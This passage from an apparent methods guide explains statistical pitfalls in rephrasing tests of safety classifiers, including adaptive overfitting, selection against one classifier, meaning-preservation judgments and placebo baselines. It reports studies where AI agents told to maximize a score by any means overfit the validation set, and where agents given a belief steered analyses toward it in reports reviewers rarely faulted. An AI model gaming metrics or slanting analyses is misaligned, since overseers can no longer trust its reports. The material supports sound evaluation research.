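With 100 attributes and 1,000 samples, this is 0.25, about eight standard errors from the truth. She fixed all her questions except the last in advance. A tester could do much the same by checking a hundred small style choices one at a time, keeping whichever option moved the scores in the desired direction, and combining those options into a single transformation.

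Blum and Hardt did something similar to a simulated competition leaderboard. They submitted sets of random guesses for 12,000 yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard scored each set on 4,000 of them. They then took a majority vote among the sets that got at least half of those right. The vote scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but only about chance on the other 8,000 labels.

Picking the highest of twenty rates, as in the earlier example, is a much milder problem, because the twenty transformations didn't depend on the seeds. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note that correcting for multiple testing is easy when the full list of tests is known and doesn't depend on the data. Holm's correction does this for significance tests. Nobody can draw up such a list for Omar, because it would have to include everything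 he would have tried if the early verdicts had been different.

#### Why the worst case is rare

Researchers often reuse test data without serious overfitting (fitting the quirks of a sample). Feldman and colleagues note that researchers have published hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, and that the best models still did well on newly collected images. Their strongest attack on that test set inflated accuracy by only about 3% after 5,000 queries. This is partly because ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, and they prove that more labels make overfitting harder. A rephrasing either flips the classifier's decision or doesn't, so a rephrasing test lacks that protection.

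Blum and Hardt offer a different explanation. If researchers react only when a new result clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the quirks of the test data. Their choices can then follow only a few possible paths, so the error in the best score stays small even after a great many attempts.

The size of the bias also depends on the analyst's goal. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine-learning models while checking their progress on a validation set. When the agents had neutral instructions, a fresh agent that had never seen the validation data could largely reproduce their results from a 32-token summary of the strategy. A summary that short has little room for memorized quirks of the validation data. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by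 any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data.

The reassurance is weaker when a test has many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the amount of test data needed to track the best score grows only with log *k* when the number of criteria is fixed, but with $\sqrt{k}$ once there are enough criteria (some multiple of log *k*). This is because a submission can be the best in many different ways, and each new "best" reveals some information about the test data. They attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, choosing a final entry from the feedback on thousands of random ones. When the feedback covered every task, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, against 49% when it covered only the overall score.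 A rephrasing test that reports rates by transformation, direction and kind of seed also gives a submission many ways to be the best, though Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to this problem.

The reassuring evidence is about whether results hold up on new examples, so it does not show whether the quantity being estimated has changed. The ten transformations that truly flip 15% would still flip about 15% of new examples, even though selecting them changed that quantity.

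### Forking paths

Even a careful, honest tester can have this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish "fishing", where a researcher runs many analyses and reports the best, from a case they consider far more common, where the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. In their notation the reported result is $T(y;\phi(y))$, where *y* is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices in analysing it. Because $\phi$ depends on *y*, the usual error rates no longer apply, even though the researcher has hidden nothing.

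Gelman and Loken discuss two psychology papers from the same journal in the same year, both on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect for women in general. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported a difference between single and married women. Both results were statistically significant. Each choice had a good reason, and Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers weren't trying out comparisons until one was significant. With only one data set, the researchers may not have noticed that they had a choice to make.

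For example, a critic of a classifier and one of its engineers might each plan to test it with twelve rephrasing transformations. Informal rewordings truly flip 15% of verdicts and formal ones 5%. Both testers start with two of each kind and have enough seeds to see the difference. The critic thinks she has found a weakness, so she makes her other eight informal. The engineer thinks he has now covered slang, which few of his customers use, so he makes his other eight formal. Each could defend every step, and neither drops any results, but her average flip rate is 13.3% and his is 6.7%.

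Researchers choose much more than the style of the rewording. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of retries, how the output is read and the metric, and notes that the options multiply. Three defensible options for each of those six give 729 versions of one experiment. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) connects this to the theory of adaptive data analysis, in which analyzing the same data repeatedly can cause overfitting even when each step looks sound.

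The best evidence on the direction of this bias comes from an experiment with AI agents, in which the experimenters could record every step the agents took. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a data set, a question and a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see the earlier results as it worked, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

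In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew over later rounds, and grew again when the agents chose what to report. On the immigration question, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents still reached opposing conclusions, though the gap was less than half as large.

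The reports showed little sign of a problem. Miao and colleagues gave 40 of them to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields, with three reviewers for each report. In 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

A belief written into an agent's instructions may well be stronger than a human tester's hunch, so the size of the effect doesn't transfer directly to human testers, but the mechanism does seem to. Exploration corresponds to writing new rephrasings in the style that has been giving the expected answer, and selection to deciding which ones to keep. A tester who has an AI agent write the rephrasings and lets it see the verdicts is running something very close to this experiment.

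### "We found what we found"

Omar might reply that he never meant to survey dull rewordings. He went looking for the interesting cases, and he found them.

Gelman and Loken consider the same reply from researchers, who might say that a paper should report what they found, not just what they expected. They are sympathetic, but they point out that while the researchers can still report the observation, the *p*-value is no longer valid because it depends on what they would have done with other data. Similarly, Omar can report his seven flips, but the 58% isn't a valid estimate because its denominator consists of whatever he chose to try.

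If a tester keeps only "interesting" rewordings, and "interesting" means that the verdict flipped, the reported flip rate is circular. Suppose one classifier changes its verdict on 10 of 1,000 rewordings and another on 200 of 1,000. A tester who keeps ten interesting cases from each will report ten flips out of ten for both.

An average over mostly harmless rewordings can hide a serious weakness. The rate for the worst single transformation would reveal it, but the tester then has to measure that transformation again on fresh seeds.

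Omar suspects that informal rewordings containing "die" cause flips, and he can also properly estimate how often they do. He could collect new seed texts, write new rewordings of that kind for all of them before running any, and report the share that flip. If 60% flipped, that would be a fair estimate of the flip rate for such rewordings. If 2% of customers' messages were worded that way, they would add 1.2 percentage points to the mean flip rate over everything customers write.

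## Comparing classifiers on transformations selected against one of them

Omar's twelve rephrasings flipped the first classifier's verdict seven times. Suppose he runs the same twelve texts through a second classifier and counts only three flips. The comparison is biased in favor of the second classifier, even though both got the same texts, because Omar wrote most of them by watching where the first classifier went wrong and never did that with the second.

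A larger example shows how much this matters. Classifiers A and B each judge 1,000 rephrased texts, and each flips on 200 of them. Their failures are independent, so B flips on 20% of texts whether or not A does:

| | B flips | B doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| A flips | 40 | 160 |
| A doesn't flip | 160 | 640 |

A tester who wants a shorter, harder test keeps only the 200 texts that flipped A. On those texts, A has a flip rate of 100% and B 20%, although the two are equally good, because the tester kept all 160 texts on which only A failed and discarded all 160 on which only B failed.

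A's flip rate on this test is 100% by construction, so B cannot do worse than A. Even if B flipped on 60% of all texts and A on only 20%, B would still look better here, with a flip rate of 60% against A's 100%.

Selecting transformations and then applying them to new seeds is less drastic. Suppose there are twenty transformations, and each classifier has five weak ones that flip half its verdicts, while the other fifteen flip 10%. Both classifiers then have an average flip rate of 20%. If the tester keeps only A's five weak transformations and B is weak on none of them, the flip rate on new seeds is 50% for A and 10% for B. If B is weak on two of the five, its rate is 26%. New seeds remove selection on noise, but selecting the transformations still changes the estimand, and does so differently for each classifier.

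### When failures overlap

Real classifiers probably fail on some of the same texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard identity to work out how often two safeguards fail together on the same input. If A and B fail at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, then

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

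Dividing by $p_A$ gives B's failure rate on the texts that A failed. When both rates are 20%, this is $0.2 + 0.8\rho$:

| Correlation | Texts on which both flip | A's rate on the selected 200 | B's rate on the selected 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 160 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The distortion shrinks steadily as the overlap grows, but it disappears only when A and B fail on exactly the same texts.

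The selected set also can't rank two other classifiers. Suppose B and C both have a true flip rate of 20%, B's failures are unrelated to A's, and C's failures have a correlation of 0.5 with A's. On the texts selected against A, B flips on 20% and C flips on 60%, so C looks three times as fragile because its failures resemble A's.

### Eighteen models and their filtered tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of distortion on real models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They tested models that answer questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, rather than safety classifiers. They also removed examples from existing tests instead of rewording them.

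They used 18 pretrained language models and four data sets, with each model in turn serving as the adversary, the model that determines which examples count as easy. A filtering algorithm called AFLite trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random subsets of the training data. It then discarded the evaluation examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until few such examples remained. They then evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered test set.

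Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On the MNLI data set, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary filtered it. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this change is noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two data sets where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

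When the tested model and the adversary had the same pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, which noise doesn't explain. The two were copies trained separately for the task, so sharing a base was enough to put a model at a disadvantage. A company that selects rephrasings against version 1 of its classifier and then compares version 2 with a competitor's product may be putting version 2 at the same disadvantage.

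In two of the data sets, five annotators had labelled each example, and they agreed less about the examples that survived filtering when the adversary was stronger. Some of the apparent failures on a filtered test may therefore be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions.

Later work partly supports this. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) removed easier questions from three common tests of language models, and some models changed rank. The new rankings could be better, since the filter was meant to remove questions that had leaked into training data or that models could answer by a trick, but the change alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The fall of models on tests filtered with their own base model is better evidence of unfairness.

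The problem with labels also affected a much more prominent test. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected candidate questions that leading models answered correctly. A question with a wrong official answer easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, later examined the chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's organizers, did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Selection probably isn't the only cause, since reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

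Selection can also inflate the scores of the models used to do it. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese test of medical safety built from questions that at least two of five models had refused to answer. One of the five, Claude Sonnet 4, was later among the 22 models tested and scored above 9 out of 10 throughout. It is hard to tell how much of that score reflects safety and how much comes from the selection, because a model that reliably refuses harmful questions will help more of them pass the filter and will also deserve a high score.

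### Two conditions for comparing flip rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing the success rates of attacks on AI systems. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the underlying estimands makes sense as evidence for the claim. A medical study that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires that the observed rates accurately measure those estimands.

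In this framework, the description of an attack includes the system the attacker developed it on. An attack is direct if that system is also the target. Otherwise it is a transfer attack. Omar's twelve rephrasings are a direct test of the first classifier and a transfer test of the second, so the comparison of seven flips with three doesn't meet the first condition.

A coherent comparison of flip rates also requires the same kind of rate, the same number of transformations per seed and the same seeds. The seeds can easily differ when measuring flips towards "harmless", because two classifiers rarely flag the same ones, so their rates are computed over different texts. *Poly-Guard* (2025) avoided this when it compared five guard models under attack, by using only texts that all five had correctly flagged before any alteration. This rule treats the five models alike, but the result doesn't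 cover harmful texts that at least one model missed in their original form.

Measurements can be invalid even when both systems are given the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still reports success rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. On the first, it counts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, it counts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures as successes.

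Detecting a flipped verdict requires no judge, but deciding whether the rephrasing kept its label does, and mistakes in that decision can penalize the better classifier. Suppose A and B both flip on 10% of faithful rephrasings, but one rephrasing in ten has accidentally turned a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse. A correctly changes its verdict on 90% of those altered requests, and B on 30%. The measured flip rates are then 18% for A and 12% for B, and the whole difference comes from cases where A was right to change its verdict. If the tester then keeps only the rephrasings that flipped A, half of the new test will consist of such cases.

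### Selecting against a pool

One proposed repair is to select against several classifiers at once. Whether it works depends on the rule for keeping a text.

If the tester keeps every text on which at least one pool member flipped, the ranking within the pool doesn't change. All of each member's failures stay in the test, so every member's failure count is divided by the same smaller total. With independent failure rates of 10% for A and 30% for B, the rule keeps 370 of 1,000 texts, and the rates rise to 27% and 81%. B still fails three times as often as A. The shorter test adds no information about A and B, though, because the tester had to run both on all 1,000 texts to build it.

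A classifier outside the pool gets an unfair advantage under the same rule. If A and B each fail on 20% of 1,000 texts, independently, the rule keeps 360 texts, and each classifier fails on 56% of them. A new classifier that also fails on 20% of texts, independently of A and B, fails on only 20% of the texts kept. This matters for any published test that people keep using after new classifiers come out.

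A stricter rule keeps a text only if every classifier in the pool failed on it. They all then have a 100% failure rate on the test, so it can't rank them.

Selecting texts by majority rule can favor a classifier that is unrelated to the others in the pool. Suppose three classifiers each fail on 20% of texts, and the tester keeps the texts on which at least two failed. If all the failures are independent, each classifier fails on 69% of the kept texts. Now suppose A and B come from the same base model and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, while C's failures are independent of theirs. The rule then keeps 152 of every 1,000 texts. A and B each fail on 89% of the kept texts and C fails on 37%, so C seems much the best of the three even though all three fail equally often on the full set.

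Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of adversaries to reduce the disadvantage to any one of them, though they didn't test the idea. They also note that this would take more resources and that the filter would still select examples with disputed labels, as it did with every adversary they tried.

### Selecting against an outside classifier

The other fix is to select the transformations against a classifier, D, that isn't being compared. Neither A nor B is then guaranteed to score 100%, and the tester can build the set without running either of them.

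If D's failures are unrelated to those of A and B, the comparison is fair, but the selection doesn't make the test harder, because A and B each still flip on 20% of the selected texts. The test becomes harder only if D shares some of their failures, and it stays fair only if D shares them about equally with A and B. If the correlation with D is 0.4 for both, both flip rates rise to 52%. If it is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, A flips on 68% of the selected texts and B on 36%.

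A classifier from another company may still share more errors with one of the classifiers being compared than with the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Models with the same developer or base architecture shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. If the same holds for safety classifiers, selecting transformations against a strong outside classifier will tend to put the stronger of the two classifiers being compared at a disadvantage.

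The 60% has no direct equivalent for safety classifiers, because they have only two verdicts, so two classifiers that are wrong about the same text always agree. The relevant measure for a rephrasing test is how often both are wrong about the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular weakness.

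There is little evidence on guard models themselves. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that Aegis Guard, a model built on Meta's Llama Guard, behaves much like Llama Guard, but bases this on a few example outputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that earlier research on layered safeguards had not measured whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs. In their own experiments, much of the association between safeguards' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get past the underlying model. Overlap of that kind would probably affect A and B about equally, unlike overlap from a common base model.

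A tester can't confirm that D overlaps equally with A and B without running all three on the unselected texts, and those runs already provide a fair comparison of A and B. When flips are so rare that the full set would be too large to run, the best available check is probably several tests, each selected against a different outside classifier with no known relation to A or B. If A beats B on all of them, the choice of D is less likely to explain the result. If the winner changes with the choice of D, the tester can't rank A and B from these tests.

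## Deciding whether a rephrasing keeps its meaning

Every flip rate so far has assumed that the rephrased text should have the same label as its seed. When that holds, a flip means that the classifier got exactly one of the two texts wrong. When the correct label changes, a flip may mean that the classifier got both right, and an unchanged verdict means that it got one wrong. For example, *XSTest* deliberately turns "kill a Python process" into "kill a person", so the verdict should flip.

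For testing a safety classifier, a rephrasing keeps its meaning if it preserves whatever the label depends on, and that varies with the labelling policy. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing language models that grade other models' answers. Each of its transformations, called operators, has a declared expected effect on the grade. An invariant operator should leave the grade unchanged, while a directional operator should move it in a stated direction, for example by adding a requirement that the answer doesn't meet. In the paper's demonstration, the AI agent that planned the audit left length changes out of the invariant group because the grading rules rewarded depth. Length changes would have been a fair test of consistency under rules that ignored depth.

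### Four hard cases

Suppose a tester turns "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" into "How might someone get into a neighbour's flat without a key?" If the policy forbids instructions that would help a burglar, both texts should get the same label, since the same answer would serve for both. If the policy is about stated intent, the rephrasing has removed the relevant part, which is the asker's reference to doing it themselves. The indirect questions of Zhou and colleagues raised the same difficulty.

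Replacing a slur with a neutral word may or may not change a sentence's label, even under a single policy. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, has separate categories for hateful slurs and for slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) labels "I hate" followed by the neutral name of a protected group as hateful, so replacing the slur in "I hate [slur]s" with that name doesn't change the label. In "You are just a [slur] to me", the slur carries most of the hate, and a neutral word leaves a rude sentence that annotators might well disagree about. Someone therefore has to judge each pair of sentences, because approving the transformation once doesn't show that it keeps the meaning everywhere.

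The principle is easy for dialect, because the same request in another dialect deserves the same label. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects and ran them through three text filters. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, compared with 43.8% in Chicano English, 32.4% in African American English and 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer of the harmful requests in Jamaican English (25.4%) than in standard American English (30.0%).

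It is hard to find someone who can confirm that a dialect version keeps the original's meaning. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In the first, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. In the second, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A judge who doesn't know the dialect may decide that a faithful version is ruder than the original and discard it. The test then loses the pairs on which classifiers tend to fail, so people who speak the dialect should judge dialect pairs.

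A disclaimer such as "I'm asking as a nurse" adds content to a request instead of rewording it. It may change the label if the policy makes an exception for medical staff, but not if the policy disregards claims that nobody can check. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a catalogue of text edits that includes added framings, such as a persona or a plea of urgency. A language model serving as judge often classified the results as different messages, which Tran considers reasonable. The tester can add a rule for disclaimers to the policy or leave disclaimers out of the set.

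### Exclusions made after the run

Suppose Ruth writes 1,000 rephrasings in advance, and 300 of them accidentally change the label. The classifier flips on 70 of the 700 faithful pairs, so its true mean flip rate is 10%. It also rightly flips on 150 of the 300 bad pairs. Ruth suspects that some of the 220 flips come from bad rephrasings, so she reads through them, correctly identifies the 150 bad pairs, and drops them.

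| What Ruth drops | Pairs left | Flips left | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
| All 300 bad pairs | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Only the bad pairs among the flips | 850 | 70 | 8.2% |

Every exclusion was correct, but the measured rate of inconsistent verdicts is still too low because the other 150 bad pairs stay in the denominator and count as consistent. Although Ruth wrote all her texts before seeing any output, her test became adaptive when she used the verdict on each pair to decide whether to inspect it.

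If *f* is the true rate, *b* the share of bad pairs, and *g* the share of bad pairs on which the classifier flips, the reported rate is

$$f\cdot\frac{1-b}{1-bg}$$

This is below *f* unless there are no bad pairs or the classifier flips on all of them. In the example, the partial clean-up gives 8.2%, which is much nearer the truth than the 22% without it. But the size of the error depends on *g*, which differs between classifiers. Classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison both flip on 10% of faithful pairs, but A flips on 90% of pairs whose label changed and B on 30%. On Ruth's 1,000 pairs, the same clean-up would give A a flip rate of 9.6% and B 7.7%, so B would still look better even though it is the worse classifier.

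Checking only the flips distorts the flip rate even more if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose Ruth catches every bad pair she reads but also wrongly rejects one faithful pair in five. If she checks all 1,000 pairs, she wrongly rejects the same share of flips and non-flips, so the rate stays at 10%. If she checks only the flips, the rate falls to 6.7%.

Medical statisticians call this problem discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives an example in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. A new test agrees with an older, imperfect one on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The investigators retest only the nine disagreements, using a reliable method that agrees with the new test in eight of them, and correct the older test's results to match the reliable method. Agreement between the two tests rises to 99.5%. But the investigators don't retest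 the 211 agreements, and both tests are wrong in seven of those, so the new test is actually right for 212 patients, or 96.4%.

Retesting only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it. The FDA notes that agreement would improve even if a coin toss replaced the reliable method. Similarly, if Ruth dropped half her 220 flips at random, her flip rate would fall from 22% to 12.4%.

Some medical studies still revise their agreement figures after retesting discrepant results, despite the guidance against it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that retesting 62 discrepant results "improved" one measure of agreement to 95.3%. The approach in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is better. A separate laboratory retested the disagreements without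 knowing the original results, and the investigators described the outcome without changing the main figures.

### Judging every pair before the run

The remedy is to judge every pair before running the classifier on any of them. Nobody can then treat flips differently from non-flips, because the classifier hasn't produced any labels yet. The judge gets the seed, the rephrased text and the labelling policy, and decides whether the two texts deserve the same label. The judge should preferably not be the tester, who may know the classifier well enough to guess which pairs will flip. A language model can do the first pass, but one related to the classifier may make the same mistakes. Hassell and colleagues follow this order, using a validating model configured separately from the audited model to check the variants that need a judgment of meaning. Rejected variants never reach the audited model.

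Some pairs will remain unclear, like the slur example. For medical tests with equivocal results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once counting those results as positive and once as negative. A tester can likewise report the flip rate with and without the unclear pairs. If the two rates are far apart, the dispute is more about the policy than the classifier.

The tester also has to decide what to do with a seed whose rephrasings all fail. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the original sentence instead, which kept their data set complete for measuring accuracy and bias. In a flip test this would be a mistake, because a text paired with itself can't flip unless the classifier's output is random. For one of their combinations of paraphrase type and generator, only 63% of inputs had any valid paraphrase. If 10% of those inputs flipped, filling the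 gaps with originals would lower the measured flip rate to 6.3%.

If Ruth has already run her test, she can still repair it. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least a subset of the agreeing cases against a reliable standard. Ruth could mix her 220 flips with 100 of the 780 non-flips, drawn at random, and give them to a judge who doesn't know which are which. About 19 of the 100 would be bad. Scaled up, that is 150 among all the non-flips, which brings the estimate back to 10%. She loses some precision, and she has to trust that the judge was blind.

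### Four ways to make rephrasings

| Method | What it covers | What it distorts | Can others reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Typos, spacing, capitals, regional spelling, listed synonyms | Ignores context, so it can change a word's sense | Yes, exactly, with the same code and random seed |
| Translation there and back | New vocabulary and word order across a sentence | Smooths out slang and tone | Only with the same version of the translation system |
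| Language model | Formality, dialect and sentence structure, on request | Makes changes nobody asked for; may refuse harmful seeds | Often not, even with the same prompt |
| Human authors | Wording that people really use, including their own dialects | Reflects the habits of a few authors | No |

With any method, a tester can store the texts and others can rerun the test on them. The last column covers making new texts of the same kind, which a second laboratory would have to do to check more than the original pairs.

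Fixed rules are the easiest to share. Tran's catalogue names 68 edits in 11 families, because two studies may use "typos" to mean different edits. Each call applies one edit. The rule-based edits depend only on the text, the settings and a random seed, and all of them gave identical output over 20 repeats with each of five seeds. A rule can still damage the meaning. When a judge model compared originals with edited versions, it accepted all the changes to layout and padding but only 74% of the word-level edits, which include swapping "their" for "there". The comparison used only six original texts, so the percentages are rough.

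Translating a text into another language and back changes more of it. Tran notes that a more distant language causes more drift, so testers can roughly control how much the text changes. Kim and colleagues used back-translation as a check. They had a second model translate every dialect request back into standard English, and found negligible differences from the original in toxicity and content. This shows that a capable translator could recover the meaning, but not that the dialect was natural, because a translator will also correct a sentence that no speaker would say. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't replace native speakers, and none took part.

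Language models offer the widest range and need the most checking. Chataigner and colleagues built a procedure called AUGMENT, which applies three checks to every paraphrase. The paraphrase must make the requested change and no other, it must preserve the meaning, and it must be something a real user might plausibly write. Human annotators accepted these shares:

| Requested change | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
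|---|---|---|
| Different prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% |

Rejected paraphrases would distort a flip rate in different ways if kept. About 7% of ChatGPT's synonym paraphrases and 13% of DeepSeek's failed because the meaning had changed, and those could produce false flips. Most of the rejected dialect paraphrases failed the first check, often because the model had changed too little. Keeping them would probably make the classifier look better at handling dialect than it is.

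Chataigner and colleagues tried to filter out unrealistic sentences automatically using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The filter worked for most types of rephrasing, but it removed so many valid dialect sentences that they stopped using it for dialect. A tester who relied on it would have removed much of the dialect from the test before running any safety classifier.

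Harmful seeds can also be lost because the model may refuse to rewrite them. Kim and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that GPT-5.4 had translated into all five dialects. The refused requests were presumably among the most blatant, so the remaining set is probably milder than the original. GPT-5.4 and one of the three filters both come from OpenAI, so the refusals may not have affected all three filters equally.

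The choice of model used to generate edits may matter little for ordinary flip tests. Hassell and colleagues made the same kinds of edit with two generators. Switching generators changed the flip rate on meaning-preserving edits by 0.5 percentage points on average, but it changed the detection rate for deliberately worsened texts by 7.5 points. These results come from grading models, not safety classifiers.

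Human authors write dialect and the shorthand of particular online communities better than any automatic method can. But people are slow and expensive, and five authors asked for twenty versions each will keep reusing their favorite techniques. A sensible approach is to have people write a smaller set for the kinds of language that models imitate badly, and to use rules for typos and spacing.

### Placebos and ordinary paraphrases

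Suppose a classifier changes its label on 15% of texts when they are rewritten in a dialect. The dialect may be the cause, or the classifier may change its label on 15% of texts after any edit of that size. The tester needs a control group to distinguish these explanations.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

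Any edit meant to change one thing also changes the wording, so Yang and colleagues compare it with edits that change only the wording. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that alters the same share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) as the targeted edit, to within half a percentage point where possible. They need to match the shares because bigger edits cause more flips. On one question about patient care, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from altering 5% of the tokens to 60%. A second, simpler baseline puts an irrelevant sentence in front of the text, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

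They used this design to revisit an earlier study, which had concluded that language models' medical advice depended on patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 comparisons against the matched paraphrases, covering four edits, three medical decisions, two models and five measures. After correction for multiple testing, five were significant. All five involved expressive wording (exclamations and words like "really") on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

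A test that finds so little might be too weak, so Yang and colleagues also tried it on cases with known answers. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time, 84 points above the baseline. When they made the patient a year older and asked the same question, four of the five measures detected no effect and the fifth was borderline. So the method can detect large effects, but it could have missed small ones because each comparison in the medical study used only 100 patient descriptions. Faulty paraphrases also inflate the baseline, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as "no more than paraphrasing", not "no effect".

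Zhou and colleagues measured the noise floor by repeating the unaltered text, but this does not replace a paraphrase baseline. In the medical study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model showed effects larger than the noise from repetition, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when compared with paraphrases.

For safety filters, Kim and colleagues used random typos as a control, adding them until the text was as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by an embedding model. Chicano English raised NSFW-T's rate of false flags on harmless requests by 28.2 points, while matched typos lowered it by 0.1, which is convincing evidence of a dialect effect. The evidence is less clear for OpenAI's moderation service. Its detection of harmful requests fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, but matched typos lowered it by 2.8, so about 60% of the drop might have nothing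 to do with dialect.

Typos are also a questionable placebo for harmful texts, because they can garble the words that trigger a filter. In one example, misspelling "grotesque" and a few other words cut a bloody scene's score from 0.77 to 0.13. Subtracting such a drop from the change caused by dialect overstates how much more the filter flags dialect. NSFW-T flagged 16.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests when they were in African American English, and subtracting the effect of typos raised that gap to 20.2 points. A fluent paraphrase in standard English would be a fairer comparison.

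A test should also include some edits that ought to change the verdict, because measuring consistency alone can favor a grader that misses real changes in quality. Hassell and colleagues audited three graders, and on one set of conversations the small model Gemma 3 4B had the lowest flip rates, at 2.4–2.8%. It was also the least able to detect when they had deliberately made an answer worse.

### Who chooses the kinds of rephrasing

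If testers may not use the classifier's failures to choose transformations, the usual alternatives are data from users, categories from linguistics, and the failures of other classifiers.

User data fits best when the goal is to estimate the flip rate in ordinary use. Chataigner and colleagues recommend choosing the group of users first and then deriving paraphrasing rules from how that group writes. A company can sample randomly from its logs, though the logs will underrepresent people who left because the classifier kept blocking them. It shouldn't sample from complaints about wrong verdicts, because each complaint is there due to a classifier mistake, which makes the choice adaptive even if customers did the selecting.

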